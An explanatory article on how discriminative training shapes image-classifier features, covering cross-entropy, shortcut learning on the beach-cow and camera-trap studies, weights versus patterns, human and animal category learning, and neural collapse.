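# Discriminative training and the features it produces: why a classifier learns what separates a class from its neighbours

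## What does it mean to train a network to discriminate?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" and "cow". Most classifiers are produced by discriminative training. People label a large number of pictures with the correct class, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network until its probabilities agree with the labels. For a picture of a dog, the network only has to give "dog" a higher probability than the other classes. It doesn't have to describe the dog, locate it in the picture or be able to draw one.

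What a network learns under this narrow requirement determines when it will fail. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others.

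### From a picture to a loss

A labelled image is a grid of pixel values together with the name of one class. The network passes the pixel values through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those in the layer before. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "floppy ear here" or "grassy texture along the bottom". Training produces these features, without anyone specifying them, by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one activation affects the next.

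The final linear step, the last layer, turns features into one raw score per class. This score is the logit, and it is a weighted sum of the features: a floppy ear might add to the logit for "dog" and subtract from the logit for "cat". Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

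$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. Training then needs a measure of how wrong the probabilities are. The usual one is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose that a picture produces logits of 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and −1 for "cow":

| Class | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Loss if this is the correct class |
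|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 1 | 2.72 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| Cow | −1 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 3.35 |

If the picture shows a dog, the loss is 0.35. It would be zero if the network gave "dog" a probability of one, and it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. Training changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of pictures.

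In this example, adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, so a feature that raises all the scores equally doesn't help the last layer. Nearly all of the loss comes from "cat". Removing "cow" from the list of classes lowers the loss on this picture only from 0.35 to 0.31, while removing "cat" lowers it to 0.05. "Cat" is here a neighbouring class of "dog", meaning a class to which the network gives appreciable probability on images of dogs.

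### Modelling the label or modelling the picture

A discriminative model learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label $y$ given the image $x$. A generative model learns the distribution of the images themselves, either across the whole collection, $p(x)$, or within each class, $p(x \mid y)$. The probability $p(x)$ is high for images like those in the collection and low for random static.

A model of each class can also classify. Bayes' rule gives the conversion:

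$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\,p(j)}$$

The term $p(y)$ is how common the class is before anyone looks at the picture. Suppose a picture is three times as probable under a model of cow photographs as under a model of sheep photographs. If cows and sheep are equally common, the probability of "cow" is 75%. If there are four sheep photographs for every cow photograph, the probability drops to 43%. A generative classifier works this way, modelling the inputs of each class and choosing the class under which the input is most probable.

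The division in Bayes' rule removes information about how typical a picture is. If a very odd picture is a thousand times less probable than an ordinary one under both models, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor and the answer is still 75%. The quantity $p(y \mid x)$ therefore shows how the classes compare, but not whether the picture is a typical cow or barely a cow at all. A discriminative model never has to compute this typicality, which a generative classifier computes and then discards.

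Ulusoy and Bishop, in *Generative Versus Discriminative Methods for Object Recognition*, say discriminative models have an advantage because a generative model may use some of its capacity on image details that are irrelevant to the label. They also expect a model trained directly to predict the label to do so more accurately, other things being equal. However, a generative model can learn from unlabelled images, and an engineer can add a new class to it without changing the old ones. It also handles combinations more easily, such as a face with both glasses and a hat, whereas a standard discriminative model needs examples of each combination in training.

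Their 2005 experiment illustrates the difference. They took 167 photographs of cows and 167 of sheep, cut small patches around points of visual interest, and trained a discriminative and a generative model with labels for whole photographs only. They then checked which patches each model assigned to the animal. The discriminative model picked out 17% of the patches on cows and 5% of those on sheep, and classified nearly everything else as background. The generative model picked out 68% of the patches on cows and 82% of those on sheep.

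That result is imperfect evidence that discriminative training finds a few telling details and ignores the rest of the animal. Ulusoy and Bishop built their discriminative model to label a whole photograph as a cow if it contained a single cow patch, and they point out that this encourages the model to look for a handful of patches. The generative model got its starting values from 60 hand-segmented photographs. It also labelled background much less accurately, recognising only 52% of the background patches in the sheep test. Both models worked from ready-made descriptions of the patches, so the result concerns which features a model selects, whereas a deep network also has to construct them.

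### ImageNet, and how little a label tells

Most of what researchers know about the features of deep classifiers comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs arranged by the nouns of WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, put its size at 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The standard training set is a much smaller subset, used in an annual competition since 2012, with 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes. For the 2012 competition, the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. Dog breeds now make up 120 of the 1,000 classes, so a network trained on this set spends much of its training learning to tell them apart.

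The team found candidate pictures by typing class names, such as "whippet dog", into image search engines, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the named object. The labels are accurate, with five errors found in a check of 1,500 test images. But each image has a single label for the whole picture, which doesn't show where the object is, and an object in the average category fills only 35.8% of the image area. In 2011 the organisers added a separate task, in which a program must also draw a box around the object, to test whether programs learned the object's appearance or its surroundings.

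Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had already based an argument on how little information a label carries. In *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* (2006), he observes that the information a labelled example provides about the mapping from images to classes is at most the logarithm of the number of classes. Measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely, that is at most 1 bit for two classes and just under 10 for 1,000.

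A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.6 million bits in raw form. Much of that is redundant, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but even compressed a hundredfold, the picture would hold over a thousand times as much information as its label. The labels also contain little information relative to the size of the network. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network of 60 million parameters trained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures. At 10 bits each, the labels come to about 13 million bits, or roughly one bit for every five parameters.

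Hinton argued that a network should first learn the hidden causes of images from the images alone, and that labels should only adjust them slightly afterwards. In a picture of a dog, for example, the dog's position, size, shape and colour explain most of the pattern of pixels, and some of these also predict the label well. On handwritten digits, a large network trained from labels alone got 2.27% of the test digits wrong, while the same network got about 1.12% wrong if it had first learned to model the images. The best published figure for label-only training on that version of the task was 1.6%, so part of the gap reflects a weak baseline. Hinton conceded in the same text that generative models rarely beat good discriminative ones at discrimination itself.

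Six years later, the 2012 network, which Hinton helped build, learned from labels alone and beat the previous best results on ImageNet by a wide margin. Its first choice was wrong on 39.7% of test pictures, and the right class was missing from its top five on 18.9%. So with enough labelled pictures, the preliminary stage was not needed for accuracy. The count of bits still shows that labels leave most of the network undetermined, but it doesn't show what determines the rest. A network may well come to represent a lot about dogs while learning to name them.

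A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows how loosely labels constrain what a network learns. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons always in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those labels perfectly, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved to other corners. A convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere in the picture, could not have used position, so the rules available to a network depended on its design as well as on the labels.

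### The cow on the beach

The standard example with real photographs is a cow. Its muzzle, horns and body are core features, which belong to the object itself and stay tied to the label when the setting changes. The grass under it is a spurious feature, which goes with the label in the training data only because cows graze on grass and people photograph them there. A network that labels an image "cow" when it detects grass is using a shortcut, a decision rule that works on data like the training data and fails when the setting changes. Using that network on photographs of cows on a beach introduces a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

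The beach cows come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on three photographs. For cows in an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another seaside picture, the tagger returned "mammal" but not "cow". This evidence is anecdotal, however often people repeat it, because it rests on three pictures and a product whose training data nobody outside the company could inspect.

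The same paper contains a far better test, which uses camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. The scenery at each location hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those locations and at nine new ones in the same region with the same kinds of animal. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double the rate at the familiar ones. A crop keeps a little of the background, and the lighting and camera also change with the location, so scenery alone probably does not account for the difference. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the pictures, together with photographs from the Serengeti, to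 measure how well recognition carries over from one region to another.

This suggests that a classifier learns differences between classes, not descriptions of them. Geirhos and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that discriminative learning picks any feature sufficient to tell the classes apart on a given dataset, without learning what realistic examples look like. The claim also applies to networks that don't rely on shortcuts. A network that tells cows from horses by the horns alone uses a core feature and will still work on pictures taken at the beach, but it has learned only how cows differ from horses, not what a cow looks like. If the claim is right, changing the list of classes should change the features the network learns, even if the pictures of cows stay the same.

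There are two serious challenges to it. One is that the network may learn the object but not use it. A feature can be present in the activations while the last layer gives it little weight. In that case the features are sound, and the network fails on the beach cow because of how it combines them. Researchers look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test what can be read from them.

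The other challenge is that the fault may lie in the data, not the objective. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, a generative model would learn the grass along with the cow, because any accurate description of those photographs includes both. No method could discover from the photographs alone that the grass is incidental. Geirhos and colleagues blame both the shortcuts available in a dataset and the way discriminative learning uses them. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to train a discriminative and a generative model on the same photographs, or keep the objective fixed and change the backgrounds.

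## What must a network know to tell dogs from cats?

If a classifier learns only how its classes differ, how useful a feature is should depend on which classes the classifier has to tell apart. Suppose, for example, that a collection contains equal numbers of dog and cat photographs, and that a classifier can detect three cues in each photograph: fur, a long snout and an outdoor setting.

| Cue | Dogs | Cats | Likelihood ratio if present | Likelihood ratio if absent |
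|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 98% | 98% | 1 | 1 |
| Long snout | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.21 |
| Outdoors | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 0.375 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of dog photographs that show a trait, divided by the share of cat photographs that show it. A long snout is 16 times as common among the dogs, so it is strong evidence for "dog". Fur has a ratio of 1, so it is useless for telling dogs from cats, even though anyone describing a dog would mention it.

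We can multiply the ratios if we assume that the cues are independent within each class, so that, for example, long-snouted dogs are outdoors as often as short-snouted dogs. Because the two classes are equally common, the product is the odds of "dog" against "cat". For a furry animal with a short snout, the odds indoors are 1 × 0.21 × 0.375, or about 0.08 to 1, so the probability of "dog" is 7%. Outdoors, the odds are 1 × 0.21 × 3.5, or about 0.74 to 1, so the probability is 42%.

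Moving the same animal from the sofa to the lawn made "dog" almost six times as probable. The increase is correct for this collection, because 42% of the short-snouted animals outdoors are dogs.

A last layer can do this multiplication by adding, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. With two classes, the difference between the logits equals the logarithm of the odds. If each cue counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the weights that give the lowest possible average loss are:

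$$z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}} = -2.54 + 0 \cdot \text{fur} + 4.33 \cdot \text{snout} + 2.23 \cdot \text{outdoors}$$

A classifier that gives both classes 50% every time has an average cross-entropy of 0.69. Using the snout lowers this to 0.36, and adding the setting lowers it to 0.30. Adding fur leaves it at 0.30.

The setting doesn't correct any errors here. Both indoors and outdoors, a long snout makes "dog" the likelier answer and a short snout makes "cat" likelier, so 12.5% of the answers are wrong whether or not the network uses the setting. But training lowers the loss, which falls when the probabilities become more accurate, even if the answers stay the same. The lawn therefore gets a substantial weight. It would change answers in photographs where the animal's head is out of view, because the probability of "dog" from the setting alone is 78% outdoors and 27% indoors.

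### The same dogs among teapots and wolves

We can now replace the cats with teapots, and then with wolves. The table adds a fourth cue, a collar, which doesn't change the results above because it is equally common on dogs and cats. The numbers are again invented. The "long snout" figure for wolves is below 100% because the cue counts only snouts visible in the photograph.

| Cue | Dogs | Cats | Teapots | Wolves |
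|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 98% | 98% | 1% | 98% |
| Long snout | 80% | 5% | 1% | 85% |
| Outdoors | 70% | 20% | 10% | 98% |
| Collar | 30% | 30% | 1% | 0.5% |

When a network has to tell dogs from teapots, fur alone lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.08, while the snout alone lowers it only to 0.30. A network could therefore do very well on this task with only a fur detector. But even a classifier that used all four cues correctly would go wrong when shown a cat. It would give a furry, short-snouted animal indoors without a collar an 82% probability of being a dog, while the classifier trained on dogs and cats would give the same animal a 93% probability of being a cat.

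Fur and snout barely help to tell dogs from wolves, and either one alone leaves the loss at 0.69. Collars are 60 times as common on the dogs as on the wolves, so a photograph with a collar almost certainly shows a dog. But most dogs in the collection aren't wearing one, so the collar alone lowers the average loss only to 0.59.

The setting separates dogs from wolves about as well as the collar does, at 0.61. An outdoor photograph was evidence for "dog" when the alternative was a cat, but it is weak evidence against "dog" when the alternative is a wolf. An indoor photograph is 15 times as likely to show a dog as a wolf. Neither the collar nor the setting is part of the animal. A real network could also use features such as the shape of the ears or the colour of the coat, but it would still gain nothing from the most obvious things that dogs and wolves have in common.

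The column for dogs is the same throughout, but the useful features change each time. This arithmetic concerns how much weight each cue should have in the final decision. A network trained on dogs and cats might still compute a fur feature as a step towards something else, such as finding the outline of the head.

### A weight is not a description

Fur got a weight of zero because it carried no information about the class and the cues were assumed to be independent within each class. When features vary together within a class, a feature that carries no information about the class on its own can get as much weight as the informative one, or more, so the weights don't reliably show what distinguishes dogs from cats.

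Suppose that the dogs in another invented collection have paler coats than the cats, and that a classifier receives two measurements. The brightness of the animal, $x_1$, depends on its coat and on the lighting. The brightness of the wall behind it, $x_2$, depends only on the lighting. Brightness is measured on a scale where the effects of coat and lighting add up. The coat effect averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a variance of 1 within each species. The lighting effect averages 0, with a variance of 9, for both species. All these quantities follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

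A classifier that used only the wall's brightness would be right half the time, no better than guessing. Using only the animal's brightness gives 62% correct answers, because a dark cat in sunshine often looks brighter than a pale dog in a dim room. Subtracting the wall's brightness from the animal's cancels the lighting and leaves only the coat, which raises accuracy to 84%. The best classifier therefore gives the wall exactly as much weight as the animal, with the opposite sign.

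Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding such weights, gives the same answer. It is optimal when the measurements in each class are normally distributed and vary in the same way in both classes. The formula is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{dog}} - \mu_{\text{cat}})$$

where $\mu$ stands for the average measurements of a class and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies within a class and how much the measurements vary together. In the example,

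$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu_{\text{dog}} - \mu_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The difference of the means is zero for the wall, but the wall still gets a nonzero weight through the inverse covariance, because its brightness rises and falls with the animal's. Someone who read the weights as a description of the two classes would wrongly conclude that dogs stand in front of darker walls than cats.

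This also means that a background can cause failures without being a spurious feature. The wall has no correlation with the label in the training data, but if the classifier were used in a building whose walls are all painted 2 units brighter, it would subtract too much. Its accuracy on dogs would fall from 84% to 16%, while it would still classify nearly every cat correctly.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, drew attention to this problem in brain research. Researchers train classifiers on many measurement channels, such as scalp electrodes, to tell which of two tasks a person is doing. They often take a large weight on a channel as a sign that the brain region under it is involved in the task. In one of the paper's examples, the first channel picks up the brain signal plus the heartbeat, the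 second picks up only the heartbeat, and the best weights are 1 and −1.

In a more extreme example with simulated data, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the task and the other has a correlation of 0.04, which is no more than chance. The best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the task. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

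Their remedy is to distinguish weights, which they also call filters, from patterns. The weights specify how to combine the measurements in order to extract a signal. The pattern specifies how strongly the signal shows up in each measurement. For a linear classifier with a single output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix times the weights. In the example with the wall, that is

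$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \cdot 2 - 9 \cdot 2 \\ 9 \cdot 2 - 9 \cdot 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the wall drops out. When Haufe and colleagues planted a signal in 64 simulated channels, the patterns recovered its location well, while most of the weight maps had an extra patch where there was no signal. Weights and patterns agree only if the channels are uncorrelated with each other, and the neighbouring pixels of a photograph are anything but. Forcing most of the weights to zero, a common way of making a model easier to read, doesn't solve the problem either, because a model with only a few nonzero weights can still extract a signal that is spread over many channels.

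In the terms used for classifiers, weights belong to a discriminative model and patterns to a generative one. For linear discriminant analysis, however, the pattern is the difference between the class means, which anyone could compute without training a classifier. It still doesn't describe a dog as a whole, because fur would again get a zero in the comparison of dogs with cats.

### Weights and patterns inside a network

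Each neuron in a deep network starts by computing a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before, as a linear classifier does with its inputs. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, therefore asked whether a neuron's weights resemble the signal it responds to. Their argument starts from the same two-channel example. They call whatever disturbs the signal the distractor. The best weights have to cancel the distractor, so if it changes direction, the weights have to change direction too, even if the signal stays the same. If the disturbance is unstructured noise, equally strong in every direction, there is no particular direction to cancel and the weights point along the signal.

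To test which of these situations holds in practice, they examined VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they took a candidate direction for the signal, subtracted the part of the neuron's input along that direction, and measured how well the remainder still predicted the neuron's output. If the direction captures the signal, the remainder should predict very little. In the first layer, the neuron's own weights captured part of the signal, but in the higher layers the weights did hardly better than random directions. Patterns estimated from the data did far better throughout the network.

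The weights' poor results are more informative than the patterns' good ones, because the method chose the patterns to do well on this measure. Kindermans and colleagues also tested the whole network by using each method to rank small patches of a picture by importance, blanking them out in that order, and recording how quickly the network's confidence fell. The simple linear patterns did worse than the weights. A refined version, which estimates separate patterns for when a neuron is active and when it isn't, did best by a wide margin. The study therefore supports the warning about weights better than it supports any particular replacement for them, and it covers only one image network. Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, later applied the method to networks that classify text and judged its explanations meaningful, though with room for improvement.

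The warning also applies to some popular ways of visualising a classifier, such as saliency maps. A saliency map shades each pixel by how much a small change in it would change the score. For a linear model, the map is a picture of the weights. A bright patch on the wall could mean that the wall is correlated with the label in the training data, or only that it helps to correct for the lighting.

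### Animals and people who learn by classifying

Psychologists who study concepts in animals face a similar problem. Typically, a pigeon or a monkey learns to sort pictures into two categories, and if it does better than chance on new pictures, the researchers credit it with the concept. Jensen and Altschul (2015), in *Two perils of binary categorization*, object that the animal needs to find only some difference between the two categories. They call the result a tailor-made classifier, because it fits the task it was trained on and may be useless for anything else.

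Experimenters often try to prevent this by removing the colour from the pictures or equalising their brightness, but Jensen and Altschul reply that there are too many possible features to rule them all out. Testing with new pictures from the same two categories doesn't help, because a rule that exploits an incidental difference between the categories will usually work on the new pictures too. The standard test for image classifiers has the same problem, since it uses new pictures from the collection that supplied the training set.

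Jensen and Altschul had no new animal data and demonstrated the problem with a simple image classifier. It sorts local details of pictures into at most 100 groups and classifies a picture by which groups appear in it. They trained it on between two and ten categories of photographs, including airplanes, motorbikes, faces and a miscellaneous category called "background". With only two other categories, the classifier got 90% of the background pictures right. Its accuracy on backgrounds fell steadily as they added categories, while its accuracy on airplanes, leopards and one set of faces stayed above 85%. They argue that the classifier had never learned anything about backgrounds, which have little in common, and had identified them by elimination.

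That fits the argument, but adding categories also makes any classification task harder, and here all the categories had to share the same 100 groups. A fall in accuracy alone therefore can't show that the classifier had used elimination. A further simulation shows how much a two-way test can overstate what a classifier has learned. After training on all 102 categories in the collection, the classifier had to match two pictures to two category names. Partial knowledge and lucky guesses were enough for it to score 72% even on categories it recognised badly, which would be a high score in many published animal studies.

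Researchers can teach people the same categories through different tasks. In classification learning, people see an item, guess its category and find out whether they were right. In inference learning, they see the category name and all but one of the item's features, and have to supply the missing feature. For example, they might see the word "cat" and a drawing without ears, and have to choose the ears that belong on it. Classification corresponds to $p(y \mid x)$, while inference is closer to $p(x \mid y)$, because people have to say what members of a category are like.

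Yamauchi and Markman (1998), in *Category learning by inference and classification*, compared people who learned by classification, by inference or by a mixture of the two. People trained on only one task did better on later questions of that type. The inference learners were also more likely to fill in a missing feature with the value typical of the category. Yamauchi and Markman concluded that the two tasks lead people to represent the categories differently. Practice could explain part of these results, since the inference learners had spent all of training filling in missing features.

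An earlier pair of experiments is harder to explain by practice, because they measured whether people could learn the categories at all. In the first of these experiments in Yamauchi and Markman (1996), *The use of exemplar information in classification-based and inference-based category learning*, a feature such as a round head looked the same every time, while in the other it came in four variations, so no two items were identical.

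| Learning task | Features always look the same | Features vary in appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 7 of 24 people failed | 23 of 24 people failed |
| Inference or mixed | over 85% succeeded | over 85% succeeded |

Yamauchi and Markman's explanation is that people who classify rely heavily on memorising individual items, while people who infer features use more abstract knowledge of the category. This supports the idea that classifying leads to narrower knowledge, but not quite in the way that a tailor-made classifier's knowledge is narrow. Memorising is a different way to get the labels right without learning what the category is like, and someone who had instead found a general difference between the categories should have been able to cope with four versions of a round head.

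Inference and classification questions differ in several ways, including what people look at and what they have to produce. Levering and Kurtz (2015), in *Observation versus classification in supervised category learning*, made a closer comparison, between classifying and observing. Observers study each item with its label, without having to guess. Both groups therefore get the same kind of information, items with their categories, and only the task differs. The observers learned more about the properties of the categories. If that is right, the narrowness of what people learn by classifying comes at least partly from the task and not only from the examples, as the claim about discriminative training requires.

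Other researchers have not consistently found that people learn better by observing. In several experiments, people learned better by classifying, most often when the items were natural or realistic, and so closer to photographs than artificial figures are. The better method may depend on whether the final test asks people to name new items or to describe the members of a category.

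## How does the loss turn neighbouring classes into features?

The dog and cat examples started with given cues, such as fur and snouts, so training only had to learn how much weight to give each one. A deep network also has to learn the features themselves, and the loss is its only training signal. The mathematics of a single training step shows which distinctions the loss encourages.

### One husky and three wrong answers

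Just before the last layer, the network represents a picture as a list of numbers, $h$, with one number per feature. For each class $k$, the last layer has a list of weights of the same length, $w_k$, which Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, describe as a template for the class. The logit $z_k$ is the sum of each feature times its weight. If $y$ is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

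$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Suppose that the logit of class $k$ rises slightly. The logarithm of the sum then rises at the rate $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_k$ that softmax gives to the class. If $k$ is the correct class, the term $-z_y$ also falls at a rate of 1. Raising a wrong logit therefore increases the loss at the rate $p_k$, and raising the correct one reduces it at the rate $1 - p_y$. Each logit depends on the features through its template, so the loss falls fastest when $h$ moves in the direction

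$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(w_y - w_k)$$

The last step works because the probabilities sum to one, which lets us write $w_y$ as $\sum_k p_k w_y$.

This push on the features is a sum with one term for each wrong class $k$. Each term is the difference $w_y - w_k$, the direction that raises the correct logit relative to the logit of class $k$, weighted by the probability $p_k$. A wrong class that already has a probability near zero therefore contributes almost nothing.

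Suppose the network gives a picture of a husky a probability of 0.60 for "husky", 0.30 for "malamute", 0.09 for "tabby" and 0.01 for "teapot". Malamutes are sled dogs that look much like huskies but have brown eyes, while many huskies have blue ones. The table shows invented templates with three features and the resulting push.

| Feature | Husky | Malamute | Tabby | Teapot | Push on the feature |
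|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.04 |
| Dog-like snout | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.30 |
| Blue eyes | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The push on "blue eyes" is 0.30 × 2 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.70, and 0.60 of that comes from the comparison with malamutes. Fur gets almost no push, because only the teapot lacks it and the teapot's probability is just 0.01. The wrong classes have a total probability of 0.40, and "malamute" has 0.30 of it, so three quarters of the weight is on telling huskies from malamutes. The size of each contribution also depends on how far apart the two classes' templates are.

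If the features moved by exactly this push, the probability of "husky" would rise from 0.60 to 0.86, and "malamute" would account for 79% of the remaining probability. When the probability of "husky" reaches 0.99, the total weight of the push has fallen from 0.40 to 0.01.

Earlier layers compute the features, so training changes the features by passing the gradient back through those layers and adjusting their weights, averaging over many pictures at each step. A network without a detector for blue eyes could develop one this way if blue eyes helped separate huskies from malamutes in enough of the pictures.

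### Why training learns only differences

Adding the same list of numbers to every template shifts all the logits of a picture by the same amount. Like adding 10 to every logit earlier, this changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. The added list also cancels out of every difference $w_y - w_k$, so it doesn't affect the push.

Training doesn't build up such a shared part either. It changes the templates along with the features. For the husky picture, the template changes are proportional to +0.40$h$ for "husky", −0.30$h$ for "malamute", −0.09$h$ for "tabby" and −0.01$h$ for "teapot". These add up to zero, so the sum of the templates stays at its random starting value. Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so gradually removes any shared part present at the start.

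A feature can therefore belong to many classes and still be useful, as long as it helps to separate at least one pair of classes. Fur, for example, helps a classifier recognise huskies if teapots are one of the other classes.

A theorem by Soudry and colleagues describes where this process leads if the features stay fixed and only the templates change. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, restate it as follows. If some set of templates can label every training picture correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches, apart from overall scale, the smallest templates that satisfy

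$$(w_y - w_k) \cdot h \geq 1$$

for every picture and every wrong class $k$. This condition contains only differences between templates. The pictures that barely satisfy it determine the solution, so a husky that nobody could mistake for anything else has no influence on where the templates end up.

### Coarse distinctions come first

At the start of training on ImageNet, a network gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001, so all the wrong classes have about equal weight in the gradient. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) divides the classes into 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others. For a picture of a husky, the 602 classes that are not animals have 60% of the weight on wrong classes. The other 119 dog breeds together have 12%, and "malamute" has 0.1%. As the network learns to rule out teapots and trucks, their probabilities fall and the remaining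 weight shifts to other dogs.

This predicts that a network should learn to tell animals from artefacts well before it can tell one breed from another. Malashin and colleagues tested this by training networks on the usual 1,000 classes and also checking whether each answer fell in the right one of the three large groups. Because a group is easier to get right than a class, they compared the result with three random groups of the same sizes. One network, ResNet-50, took 6 epochs (passes through the training pictures) to reach 95% of its best accuracy on the real groups and 64 epochs on the random ones.

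The same order appeared in three other image networks, on a smaller image collection and in a network that classifies text. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) describes a similar pattern in 100 networks learning five classes of small mammals. The networks at first used only a few of the five labels and became more specific later.

The evidence for the order is good, but it doesn't establish the cause. Malashin and colleagues attribute the order to features that many classes share. Pictures of every dog breed can help train a fur detector, but far fewer pictures can help train a detector for blue eyes, so the fur detector improves faster. That could happen alongside the shift in the weights of the push, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

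It is also unclear where in the network the coarse distinctions arise. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues found in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) that early layers could separate high-level groups quite well after a few epochs. Malashin and colleagues found that later layers were always better at separating both the large groups and the individual classes.

They also compared the distances between classes in the network's features with the distances between the same classes in WordNet. The two sets of distances quickly became more alike over the first five epochs, reached a correlation of about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then became less alike. The network had learned which classes are similar, for example that huskies are more like malamutes than like teapots, but it gradually lost some of that information.

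### What happens to variation within a class

The total weight of the push on a picture is $1 - p_y$, whatever makes the network confident in the correct class. If blue eyes and a harness are enough to raise the probability of "husky" to 0.99, the picture provides little further pressure to learn the shape of the muzzle or the curl of the tail.

But some pressure always remains, because the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. Researchers often continue training long after the network labels every training picture correctly. Training then pushes hardest on the husky pictures that the network is least confident are huskies, which is a rough reason to expect the huskies' features to become more alike.

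Papyan and colleagues found that this goes remarkably far. They call the result neural collapse, and it has four parts:

- The features of all training pictures in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means end up equally far from their common centre and at equal angles to each other, as far apart as possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
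- The templates in the last layer line up with the class means.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the picture's features.

For $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches $-1/(C-1)$. With 1,000 classes, the angle approaches almost exactly 90 degrees. The mean for "husky" is then no closer to the mean for "malamute" than to the mean for "teapot", which fits the loss of similarity that Malashin and colleagues measured in later training.

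The weights and patterns now agree. The earlier classifier had to subtract the brightness of the wall because lighting varied within each species. Once the features no longer vary within a class, the classifier has no such variation to cancel, and its template can match the class mean. But the template describes the class only in terms of features from which training has removed nearly everything except the label.

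Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models, using three network designs and seven image collections, and measured how closely each model approached this state. They argued that the collapse brings benefits, including better accuracy on new images. Test accuracy rose between zero training error and the end of training in 18 of the 21 combinations of design and collection, but the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three falls were on ImageNet, where one network's accuracy dropped from 65.0% to 62.4%.

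Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether the features of new pictures collapse too. They compared the spread of features within each class with the distance between the class means. On training pictures the spread usually shrank towards zero, although some networks kept a noticeable amount. On test pictures it never became negligible. Neural collapse therefore mainly describes how a network fits its training pictures, and the network's features can still differ from one new husky to another.

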